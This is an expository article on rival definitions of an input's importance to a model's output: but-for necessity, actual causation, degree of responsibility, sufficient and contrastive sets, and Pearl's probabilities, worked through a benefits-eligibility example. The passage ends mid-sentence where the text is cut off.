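# Necessity, sufficiency and Shapley contribution as rival definitions of an input's importance

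## What does it mean for an input to be important to a model's output?

A bank's model may take in the fields of a loan application and return a probability of default. A language model takes in a prompt, often with documents attached, and returns text. People who rely on these outputs often want to know which parts of the input were important in producing them. An engineer may want to find the passage that led to a wrong answer, or an auditor may want to know whether a loan decision depended on the applicant's age.

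An input is any separable part of what the model receives, such as a data field, a word or a retrieved passage (much of the literature uses the word "feature"). An attribution method scores each input's importance to one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count dozens of such methods from the last decade. Scores from different methods look alike but can mean different things, and two methods can rank the same inputs in different orders.

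Language models can also produce such rankings when asked which inputs influenced them. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had Claude, GPT and Gemini models match clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that most influenced each choice. An operator might use that list to diagnose errors or to decide when a person should step in. Whether the list is right depends on which of several possible definitions of "influenced" we use.

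All of these definitions concern what caused the model's output rather than what supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that misreads a fact in a document and writes a false statement. A search for passages that support the statement may find none, but a search for passages that caused it should find the one the model misread.

An input's importance also depends on how many outputs are considered. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction such as one patient's diagnosis, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a benefits model applies a special rule to applicants over 80. For an 85-year-old, the age field may determine the outcome. Across a hundred thousand applicants, nearly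 all of them younger, scrambling the age column would barely reduce the model's accuracy. When a model explains its own answer, the relevant notion is importance to that one output, which an average over a dataset cannot replace.

### Three choices behind a score

Most attribution methods remove inputs and measure how the output changes. Covert and colleagues found this principle in 26 existing methods. They also point out that it is much older than machine learning, since John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" infers causes by comparing cases that differ in a single factor. The 26 methods differ in how they remove inputs, which output they measure, and how they summarise the results.

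A model trained on 18 data fields needs 18 values to run, so a researcher who removes a value must replace it with another, called the baseline. The baseline can be a fixed value, such as zero or the field's average, or a blank, such as a grey patch in a photograph. The researcher can also draw many replacement values from real data and average the model's outputs over them. Removal is a little easier with language models, since a prompt can have almost any length. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text they want to remove, though they note that a placeholder would also work.

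The choice of baseline can affect how important an input appears. Covert and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used zero as the baseline for each pixel. Empty pixels already had the value zero, so "removing" them changed nothing and they always scored zero, even though the empty space at the top of a handwritten 4 is what distinguishes it from a 9.

Sarpong and Commey give an even smaller example, a model that multiplies two numbers. Given 1 and 1, it outputs 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), changing either number alone leaves the output at 0, and a method that splits credit evenly gives each number one half. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first number already has its actual value, so the second gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they explain different changes, one from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the other from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

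The same thing shows up in experiments with language models. On two Claude models, Pawar and colleagues replaced a factor that the model had cited with a sharply different value and recorded how often the decision changed. On average, it changed 62% of the time for the factor cited first, 44% for the second and 32% for the third. When they blanked the factors out instead, the figures fell to 53%, 34% and 25%, but the order stayed the same. With a milder replacement, the order disappeared. In a task where models rated the riskiness of prompts, the researchers swapped each risky segment for another of the same type, and the figures were 31%, 33% and 31%. That makes sense, because such a replacement keeps most of the original information.

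A researcher who draws replacement values from data can either ignore the remaining inputs or draw only values that fit them. Ignoring them produces some absurd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Drawing only values that fit them can give credit to an input that the model never uses. For example, if a model uses income and ignores postcode, replacing an applicant's income with incomes typical of their postcode will make the output vary with the postcode. Covert and colleagues favour the second approach for learning about relationships in the data, but they concede that other approaches may be better for finding out how the model calculates its predictions. The two approaches give the same results only when the inputs are statistically independent, which they rarely are in real data.

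The second choice is which output to watch. For a classifier, the obvious candidate is the probability of the class it chose. A researcher could also watch the model's error against the true answer. This shows whether an input made the prediction more correct, but it reveals less about why the model made it. Language models produce text, which researchers must first turn into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls functions that do this "scalarizers". Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability that the model would still produce its original response. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, score how similar the new text is to the original. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, their set-up also allows averaging the score over several runs.

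With a way to remove inputs and an output to watch, every set of inputs has a number attached to it. The value function, v(S), is the model's output, or its average output, when only the inputs in the set S keep their actual values. If f is the model, x the actual values and b a fixed baseline, then

v(S) = f(x for the inputs in S, b for all the others).

So v(all inputs) is the output to explain, and v(no inputs) is the baseline output, which need not be zero. Naudot and colleagues point out that an empty prompt is still valid, and a language model will respond to it.

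The third choice is how to summarise the value function, which is far too big to read in full. Three inputs have 8 sets, 20 inputs have over a million, and a document of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹. For a document of that length, Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated their scores from 32 random deletions. A method has to reduce the value function to one score per input or a short list of inputs. It might report a single difference, such as the output with everything present minus the output with one input missing. It might search for a small set of inputs that keeps the output high without the rest. Or it might average over many sets, as the Shapley value does.

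Any way of removing inputs can be combined with any output and any summary. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. The main family of methods outside their scheme removes nothing and measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input.

### Two copies of a rule and one record

A small example is enough to pull the definitions apart. An assistant built on a language model has to judge whether someone is eligible for a benefit. Its prompt contains three passages:

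- A, a copy of the eligibility rule;
- B, a second copy of the same rule, from another document;
- C, the applicant's record.

The assistant answers "eligible" only if it has the record and at least one copy of the rule. We assume that it did not learn the rule in training and that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. We remove a passage by deleting it. The output is 1 if the answer is "eligible" and 0 otherwise. Then v(S) = 1 if S contains C and at least one of A and B, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

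| Passages kept (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

The bottom row is what actually happened: all three passages were in the prompt and the assistant answered "eligible".

Facts are often repeated in real documents, as the rule is in this example. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined a standard set of questions about long PDF files. The set's creators had marked where each answer could be found. For 19.5% of the questions in the test sample, a required fact also appeared elsewhere in the document with the same value. The share was about half for financial reports, which give the same figure in several statements. These shares are probably too low. A language model did the labelling, and when two people rechecked a sample, their corrections raised the overall estimate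 to 30% or slightly more.

When a fact is repeated, removing one copy often leaves the answer unchanged. Yuan and colleagues took questions that four models had answered correctly with a second copy of the fact in view, and covered the marked location. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with only 20% to 53% when the researchers covered every copy they knew of. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and some answers survived the second test only because the value was still visible in a figure or a logo. Even so, the gap is wide for all four models, and it matches the pattern in the table, where the answer survives the removal of A but not the removal of both A and B.

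Yuan and colleagues note that if two passages state the same fact, covering either or both cannot show which one the model read. The value function records only the model's output for each set of passages, not how the model produced it.

### Which passage mattered most?

There are four main candidates for what "important" means:

- Necessity: an input is important if removing or changing it, with all else kept, changes the output.
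- Sufficiency: an input is important if keeping it preserves the output, whatever the other inputs are.
- Local sensitivity: an input is important if a very small change to it moves the output a lot.
- Shapley contribution: an input is important to the extent that adding it changes v, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

Passage C seems to have mattered most to the answer "eligible", since every set that scores 1 contains it. It is harder to say whether A mattered. The assistant gives the same answer with only B and C, which is a reason to think A did not matter. But adding A to C alone raises the score from 0 to 1, which is a reason to think it did. Two people can therefore agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whether A mattered.

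Attribution scores often don't settle which inputs are important. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues that it is not always clear what a large gradient (the usual measure of local sensitivity) or a high Shapley value implies about an input's importance. It instead starts from explicit definitions of necessity and sufficiency, though even these two can select different inputs.

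Two attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. The thesis to test is that they disagree partly because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey hold a strong version of this thesis, in which every attribution method rests on assumptions about what importance is, and asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between methods, which is why the thesis includes the word "partly". Two methods that share a definition can still use different baselines or measure different outputs. A method can also be bad at estimating the quantity it defines. Nobody computes 3 × 10²⁹ values, and even when someone does try every set of inputs, chance variation in a language model's answers can distort the score.

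The example rules out these other explanations because it has one baseline, one output and one value function, whose eight values are all known exactly. If the definitions rank A, B and C differently, the difference must come from the definitions themselves.

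## Would the output have changed without the input?

An input is necessary if the output would have changed without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that the law uses the same test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have occurred but for the first. This is why it is called the "but-for test".

Running the test on the benefits assistant takes three more prompts, each with one passage missing.

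| Passage removed | v(all) − v(all except that passage) | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| A (the rule) | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| B (the second copy) | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| C (the record) | 1 − 0 = 1 | yes |

The differences in the middle column are the leave-one-out effects. By this test, the applicant's record is necessary but neither copy of the rule is, even though the assistant needs at least one copy to reach "eligible". Few of the methods that depend on this test have "necessity" in their names.

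### Leave-one-out scores and counterfactual explanations

A leave-one-out score is a but-for test with a number attached. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), a passage's score is the fall in the log-probability of the model's original response when the passage is missing:

score(i) = log p(response | all passages) − log p(response | all passages except i).

If removing a passage cuts the response's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage scores log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability stays at 0.8, the passage scores 0. The score measures necessity because the rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the score is what the passage adds when all the others are already present.

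Commercial services often withhold the probabilities that this calculation needs, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out. A researcher can still check whether the answer itself changes, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The number of runs is another obstacle, because a prompt with 500 passages needs 501. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all the scores to within a chosen error. The number of runs it needs depends on that error and not on the number of passages. More accurate estimates would not help with the rule in our example, though, because the exact scores for A and B are zero.

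A counterfactual explanation for a rejected loan applicant might be "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that changes the output. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, show that this is also a but-for test. The program changes some inputs, keeps the rest as they were, and gets a different output, so the inputs it changed are a but-for cause of the original output.

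They also use this idea to score an input by the share of its alternative values that would change the output if everything else stayed the same. This score is closely related to the "probability of necessity" in the literature on causation. It allows an input to be more or less necessary. For example, changing an applicant's income might reverse the decision for 70% of the alternative incomes, while changing their postcode might reverse it for only 5% of the alternative postcodes.

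In the benefits example, the smallest change that reverses the answer is deleting C. Deleting both A and B also reverses it, but is a bigger change. A search that stops at the smallest change would return only the record and omit the rule.

### How far does the output have to move?

The assistant in the example has only two possible scores, so any change returns it to the score of an empty prompt. Most models have a wider range of outputs. Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 80%, and its baseline output is 50%. Replacing the applicant's income lowers the output to 70%. Income passes the but-for test because the output changed, but the output is still two thirds as far above the baseline as it was before.

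An input passes a stricter test if removing it returns the output to the baseline, so that v(all inputs except i) = v(no inputs). Passage C passes both tests. In a model that adds up several positive contributions, every input passes the weaker test but none passes the stricter one, because the other contributions remain.

Whether one event caused another can depend on which alternative we compare the outcome with. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, discusses a forest that heavy April rain saves from burning in May, but that lightning sets alight in June. On their account, the rain did not cause the fire, but it did cause a fire in June rather than in May. Claims about a model's inputs also need to specify the alternative. If we delete the applicant's record, the assistant might reply "not eligible" or ask for the record. Both replies differ from "eligible", but at most one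 of them is what the assistant would write in response to an empty prompt.

### When either input would have done

Passages A and B both score zero because each makes the other unnecessary. This is overdetermination, in which two or more inputs would each have secured the output without the others. The zero for A correctly indicates that A wasn't needed given B, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rule didn't matter.

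Repeated text is only one source of the problem. Mothilal and colleagues describe a model with three inputs that can each be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5.

When all three inputs are 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers it to 0.2 and changes the output. Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 lowers it to exactly 0.5, and the output stays the same. All eight combinations give the same table as for the three passages, with x₁ in place of the record. But here the output stays the same without x₂ or x₃ because the sum starts far enough above the threshold, so the two inputs don't have to be related. One could be an applicant's savings and the other their years in a job.

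Whether an input was necessary can depend on the threshold for the outcome, even when the inputs stay the same. Halpern imagines that one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies' waste was necessary. If it takes 80, only the larger company's was. If it takes 50, neither was.

A researcher who reads a zero as "this input did not matter" can be badly mistaken. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends leave-one-out scoring to sort passages by whether the model relied on them or already knew their content from training. The procedure discards negative scores, converts the rest into shares of the total, and attributes any passage whose share is below an equal split mainly to the model's prior knowledge. If we applied it to the scores 0, 0 and 1, it would label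 both copies of the rule as something the assistant already knew, even though we assumed the assistant had never seen the rule before.

Yuan and colleagues build the same reading into a safety check called EVICT. It covers the part of a document that a model has cited, asks the question again, and withholds the answer if it has not changed, on the grounds that an unchanged answer did not come from the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that duplicated evidence will trigger the check by mistake. They also advise against using it for questions about charts, where most of the answers that stay the same are correct.

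### Removing several inputs together

One fix is to test sets of inputs. Removing A and B together gives v(all) − v(C only) = 1 − 0 = 1, so the two copies are jointly necessary, and the pair is minimal because neither is necessary alone. The answer therefore requires C and at least one of A and B, which matches our description of the assistant.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, argue for testing subsets of any size, because tests of single inputs cannot detect interactions. But there can be too many subsets to test. Twenty inputs give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the redundancy may involve more than three inputs.

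With documents, the researcher can narrow the search to passages that state the same fact. Yuan and colleagues covered every known copy of a fact to test whether an answer depended on it, since covering one location shows only whether the answer needs that location. When the fact's key text appeared in only one place, 11% to 33% of answers survived covering it, far fewer than when there were copies. The single-location test therefore works reasonably well when nothing is repeated.

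Finding the copies by hand is slow. In three of the models, covering the copies that a program found closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all the known ones. A cruder program, which covered every match for the key text without checking whether it stated the fact, reduced survival at least as much. But it covered three times the area, and hiding more of a page makes it harder to know why the answer changed.

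However, a test on a set gives no information about its individual members. If we ask how much A mattered, the fact that {A, B} was necessary may not seem to answer the question.

### Changing other inputs first

Halpern and Pearl have a different repair, which keeps the focus on single causes. The but-for test changes one thing in the situation as it actually was. They allow us to change other things first and then apply the test. Slightly simplified, X is an "actual cause" of an outcome if

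1. X and the outcome both occurred;
2. there is some change to the other factors after which the outcome still occurs with X in place, but does not occur if we change X as well;
3. X contains nothing superfluous (otherwise "striking a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire).

To test passage A, we first delete B. The assistant still answers "eligible", since v(A and C) = 1. Then we delete A as well, and the answer changes, since v(C) = 0. So A is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning B is too. C was already a but-for cause, and every but-for cause is an actual cause.

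The actual-cause definition can tell a redundant input from an irrelevant one, which the but-for test cannot. If we add a fourth passage, D, about parking at the benefits office, both A and D have a leave-one-out effect of zero. But no change to the other passages would make the answer depend on D, so D, unlike A, is not an actual cause.

A drawback of the definition is that it can count too many things as causes. Halpern describes an election with 19 voters in which one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. Only the winner's supporters are causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, the loser's two supporters become causes of the winner's victory too. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the score would have been 9–2–8, and one of the loser's supporters could then have forced a tie by also switching.

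Partly because of such cases, Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold some of the other factors fixed, but only at the values they actually had. If lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest, neither is a cause by itself under this version. The pair is the cause, and each member is "part of a cause". This version gives the same result for the passages as the test on sets.

The 2015 version of the definition distinguishes a fire that needed both the lightning and the match from a fire that either could have started alone. The earlier version counts each as a cause in both cases, which fits how people talk, since they do say that a match caused a fire even when lightning would have started it anyway. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation to be the right one, and thinks the most we can do is show that it is useful.

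### Degrees of responsibility

"Actual cause" is a yes-or-no label, and it puts A, B and C on the same level. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a score. An input's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes we need to make before the output depends on that input. If the input is not an actual cause at all, its degree of responsibility is 0.

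The output already depends on C, so k = 0 and C's score is 1. It depends on A or B only after we delete the other, so k = 1 for each and both score 1/2. With ten copies of the rule in the prompt, each copy would score 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters have to change sides before any single vote decides the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets 6 votes and the loser 5, each of the winner's six voters is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. Responsibilities add up to 6 in the close election and to 2 in the benefits example, so they are not shares of anything.

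Halpern (2014) admits in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that this simple formula is naive. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them between the candidates, while another controls a single vote. Both back the same candidate, who wins. The voter with one vote gets a responsibility of 1/2, because only one other voter has to change, to a 500–500 split, for that vote to be decisive. The formula counts how many other voters must change, but not how much they must change or how likely they are to do so. In a model with numerical inputs, a tiny input could get 1/2 in the same way.

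Halpern considers some alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster as k grows. With two copies of the rule the scores are the same, but with ten copies each would score 1/512 instead of 1/10. Another is to count how many different changes to the other inputs would make a given input decisive. The idea of necessity gives no reason to choose one over another. All of them rank C above A, and A above the passage about parking, but the size of the gap between A and C depends on the formula.

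### Needed or used?

So far we have treated A and B alike. Suppose instead that the assistant is an agent that opens documents one at a time and stops looking once it has found the rule. It opens A, finds the rule, reads the applicant's record and answers without ever opening B. If A had been missing, it would have opened B and given the same answer.

This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it. It differs from overdetermination, where both causes operate. Removing A would not change the output, so A fails the but-for test even though it is the only copy the agent read. The value function is the same as before, so the earlier repairs also treat A and B alike. The set {A, B} is necessary under the test on sets, and the degrees of responsibility calculated from the table are 1/2 for the copy the agent read and 1/2 for the copy it never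 opened.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give a version with higher stakes. A bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her for being a woman. So neither her gender nor her bad credit passes the but-for test alone. The two pass together, but treating them as a joint cause blames them equally, even though the bank never looked at her credit score.

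A second bank might check everybody's credit and reject anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. It would make the same decision as the first bank for every possible applicant, but Alice's credit would count against her only at the second bank. No calculation based only on inputs and decisions can distinguish the two banks, even if it covers every combination of inputs.

An intermediate step separates them. Urbaniak and colleagues apply Halpern's 2015 definition and hold one such fact fixed, that Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man who had not failed a check, the bank would have granted the loan, so her gender was a cause. Her credit score was not a cause, because no fact we could hold fixed would make the decision depend on it. The same reasoning works for the agent. If we delete A while holding fixed that the agent did not open B, the agent no longer has the rule. So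 A, but not B, was a cause of the answer.

In an example from Halpern and Pearl, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If we describe only the two throws and the broken bottle, nothing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a description must include something that would have been different if the other candidate had been the cause, such as whose rock hit the bottle. Courts look for such evidence when they ask which side of the body a bullet entered. For the agent, it would be a log of the files it opened.

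Adding the intermediate step also changes the degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw 1/2 when the description contains only the throws, and 1 when it includes the hits, while Billy's throw drops to 0. They concede that the calculation is somewhat odd, because we have to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw and that Billy, whose aim is perfect, still misses. If we rule out that scenario as unreasonable, Suzy's score goes back to 1/2. The agent's case is odd in the same way, because we had to imagine that the agent finds no rule in A and still leaves B unopened, which this agent would not do.

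When a language model receives all three passages in one prompt, its intermediate steps are numbers inside the network rather than a log of opened files, but researchers can test those too. In activation patching, they run the model on an altered prompt, copy the value of one component, insert it into the original run and see whether the output changes. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this is another but-for test, so it overlooks components that duplicate each other's work. Pre-emption also occurs inside the network. When researchers disable one component, a backup can take over, and the output barely changes.

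An input can also affect the process without the output depending on it. Mueller repeats a philosophers' example about a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Something similar could happen to the benefits assistant. A misleading note in the prompt might lead it to read the record a second time, and the second reading might prevent a mistake that only the note could have caused. The assistant would have used the note, because the note changed how it reached its answer, but it would have given the same answer without it.

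## Is the input enough to produce the output?

The but-for test removes part of the prompt. We can also keep part of the prompt and let the rest vary. A set of inputs is sufficient if keeping it preserves the output whatever the other inputs are.

In the benefits example, each passage outside a set is either present or absent, so the set is sufficient if it scores 1 and still scores 1 whatever passages we add. {A, C} is sufficient because {A, C} and {A, B, C} both score 1, and {B, C} is sufficient for the same reason. All three passages together are also sufficient, but they include a redundant copy of the rule, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

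No single passage is sufficient. A passage's effect alone is the output with only that passage minus the output with no passages, and it is 0 for all three passages. Passage C, the record, was the only one with a leave-one-out effect, but it cannot settle the answer without a rule.

In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) call an input "necessary" if every sufficient set contains it and "relevant" if at least one minimal sufficient set does. C is necessary in this sense, A and B are relevant, and the passage about parking is neither.

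### Guaranteed, likely or close enough

The strictest version of sufficiency comes from logic. If f is the model, x the actual inputs and z any other possible inputs, then S is sufficient if

f(x for the inputs in S, z for all the others) = f(x) for every z.

Researchers call a minimal set of this kind an "abductive explanation". *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The model predicts "reads" if the text is short and either the thread is new or the author is known. This has the same form as the benefits rule, with length in place of the applicant's record. For a short text by a known author on a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. But {short, known author} is also one, because it guarantees "reads"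 whether or not the thread is new.

A guarantee is hard to meet, since a single odd combination of the other inputs can disqualify a set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report a common complaint that strict sufficient sets are often too large to be informative. The usual remedy is to vary the other inputs at random and accept a set if the output stays the same with at least some probability δ:

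P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ.

This can shorten explanations a lot. In one test from *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), a model had 13 inputs and the strict sets contained 6.8 of them on average. With a 90% threshold and a low target for size, the average fell to 3.0, and those sets still preserved the prediction about 93% of the time.

The Anchors method uses a probabilistic version of sufficiency. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early form, which searches for the shortest rule, such as "education is high school or less", that keeps the prediction the same with high probability. That probability is the rule's precision. Among rules that are precise enough, later forms look for the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of cases it applies to. Anchors has to estimate precision by sampling, so a rule's true precision can be below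 the threshold. Watson and colleagues ran Anchors on 100 credit applicants with a threshold of 90%, and by their measure the rules for 14 applicants fell short.

A set of facts that is probably sufficient can also become insufficient when we add another true fact, which cannot happen with strict sufficiency. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a job or a guarantor. Nine in ten applicants have a job and, independently, one in ten has a guarantor. Ben has a guarantor but no job, so the model approves him. If we keep none of Ben's details and draw both at random, the model approves 91% of the time, so the empty set is sufficient at a 90% threshold. If we keep only the fact that Ben has no job, approval drops to 10%, so that set is insufficient.

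A third version suits models with numerical outputs. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam call a set ε-sufficient if the average output with that set kept is within ε of the original output, so that

|v(all inputs) − v(S)| ≤ ε.

The average can hide a lot of variation. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 on the original input, but when we keep only S, it outputs 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average is still 0.5, so S counts as sufficient even with ε = 0, although every individual output is off by 0.5.

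### How sufficient sets relate to necessary ones

In the previous section, we found two minimal sets whose removal changes the assistant's answer, {C} and {A, B}. Researchers call a set of inputs "contrastive" if changing it can alter the output.

| | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | {A, C} and {B, C} |
| Contrastive | {C} and {A, B} |

Each row of the table determines the other. {A, C} and {B, C} are the only minimal sets that share a passage with both contrastive sets, {C} and {A, B}. For example, {A, C} shares C with the first and A with the second, so if we drop either passage, it no longer overlaps with one of them. Likewise, {C} and {A, B} are the only minimal sets that share a passage with both {A, C} and {B, C}. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this duality holds for any classifier.

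A set of inputs is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one input with every contrastive set. If a set S shares no input with some contrastive set, changing that contrastive set can change the output while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the inputs outside S alters the output, so those inputs contain a contrastive set that shares no input with S.

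The duality shows the mistake in the reading example, which is to treat {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. If it were, {new thread} would be a contrastive set, and changing the thread alone could alter the prediction. It can't, because the author is known.

It also follows that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Necessity and sufficiency therefore involve the same inputs when we apply them to sets, but they can give different results when we apply them to a single input. An input that passes the but-for test is a contrastive set by itself, so every sufficient set must include it, but it may be far from sufficient on its own.

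The duality holds only if both tests allow the same changes. If a researcher tests necessity by deleting passages but tests sufficiency by replacing passages with arbitrary text, the duality may fail.

### Pearl's probabilities

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that measure how necessary and how sufficient a factor is across a range of cases. Here x means that the factor is present and x′ that it is absent, while y means that the outcome occurs and y′ that it does not. A subscript shows what we set by intervening, so yₓ means that the outcome would occur if we made the factor present.

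- The probability of necessity is PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y). Among cases with both the factor and the outcome, it is the share that would lose the outcome without the factor.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′). Among cases with neither, it is the share that would gain the outcome if we added the factor.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′). Among all cases, it is the share in which the outcome would occur with the factor and would not occur without it.

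Suppose the benefits assistant receives 100 prompts, half of which contain passage A.

| Other passages | Prompts with A | Prompts without A | Answer with A | Answer without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C but not B | 20 | 20 | eligible | not eligible |
| B and C | 20 | 20 | eligible | eligible |
| no C | 10 | 10 | not eligible | not eligible |

Forty prompts contain A and get the answer "eligible". Removing A would change the answer for the 20 that lack B, so PN = 20/40 = 0.5. Thirty prompts lack A and get "not eligible". Adding A would change the answer for 20 of them, so PS = 20/30, or about 0.67. The answer depends on A in the 40 prompts in the top row, so PNS = 0.4.

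The three are connected by a formula:

PNS = PN × P(x, y) + PS × P(x′, y′).

Here that gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.4.

In most applications, we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. For example, a patient either took the drug or did not. *Causality-Based Feature Importance Quantifying Methods* (2023) explains that data alone often give only upper and lower limits for these probabilities in such cases. With a model, we can run the prompt both with and without the input.

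However, that makes it less clear what PN adds when we want to explain one output. We already know that removing A from our original prompt does not change its answer. The 0.5 measures how often A is needed across similar prompts that contain A and get the answer "eligible".

### Turning PNS into a score

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, use PNS in an attribution method called FANS. They start with a model that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, and ignores a third input, x₃. All three inputs are 1 and all three baselines are 0. Whichever inputs we reset to 0, the difference never exceeds 1, so the output stays at 0. Scoring inputs by removing them therefore gives both x₁ and x₃ a score of zero, even though the model uses x₁.

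Their solution is to test other data points as well as the original. To disturb a set of inputs, they take data points whose values for those inputs are close to the actual ones, and reset each input in the set to its baseline with probability one half. They then treat the disturbance as the cause and a noticeable change in the output as the effect. For a set s:

- PN is how often disturbing the other inputs leaves the output unchanged, among samples where disturbing s changed it.
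- PS is how often disturbing s changes the output, among samples where disturbing the other inputs left it unchanged.

To estimate each of PN and PS, the program selects samples that meet the condition, then applies the opposite disturbance and counts the results. It combines the two estimates with the formula for PNS above to get the score for s.

The names can be confusing because the cause is now the disturbance rather than the input. A high PS means that disturbing s is enough to change the output, which is closer to what we have called necessity. A high PN means that the output tends to stay the same when s is left alone and the rest is disturbed, which is closer to sufficiency.

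If we applied FANS to the benefits assistant using only the original prompt, A would score zero, since removing it never changes the answer. A could score above zero only if we included other prompts that contain A but not B. Including them would distinguish A from the passage about parking, but the score would no longer describe the original prompt alone.

The score is defined as the highest PNS over all definitions of "close" and "noticeable", but Chen and colleagues set both by rules of thumb. FANS does well on tests that resemble the score's definition. On a network of scientific papers called Citeseer, removing the inputs that FANS scored highest changed 76% of predictions, against 52% for the next-best method, and keeping only those inputs changed none. On an artificial dataset where the right inputs are known, FANS had a recall of 58%, slightly behind two other methods at 60% and 62%.

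### Precision and recall

Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity differently. Their probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor that also have the outcome, P(y | factor). Their probability of necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor, P(factor | y). These are, respectively, the precision and recall of the factor as a test for the outcome.

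Of the 50 prompts that contain A, 40 get the answer "eligible", so the precision of A is 0.8. Of the 60 prompts that get that answer, 40 contain A, so the recall of A is about 0.67. Pearl's measures for the same prompts were 0.67 for sufficiency and 0.5 for necessity.

The gap is wider for an irrelevant passage. Suppose half the prompts of each kind also contain the passage about parking. Adding or removing it never changes an answer, so Pearl's PN and PS are both 0. But its recall is 0.5, and its precision is 0.6 because the assistant answers "eligible" to 60% of all the prompts. Precision therefore means little until we compare it with how often the outcome occurs overall.

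Recall is more useful for judging whether a list of explanations is complete. The set {A, C} has a precision of 1, but it covers only 40 of the 60 prompts that get "eligible". The other 20 contain B and C without A, so if {B, C} is added, the list covers all 60. Watson and colleagues wrote a program, LENS, that lists every minimal set above a chosen precision and reports how much of the outcome the list covers. They argue that Pearl's definitions have no equivalent of this. On their analysis, Pearl's necessity is a second kind of sufficiency, in which removing the factor is enough to produce the opposite outcome.

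### Asking for both at once

A set can be sufficient without being necessary, or the other way round. Bharti and colleagues therefore search for small sets that are close to both. For necessity, they use an approximate form of the previous section's stricter test, and call a set ε-necessary if

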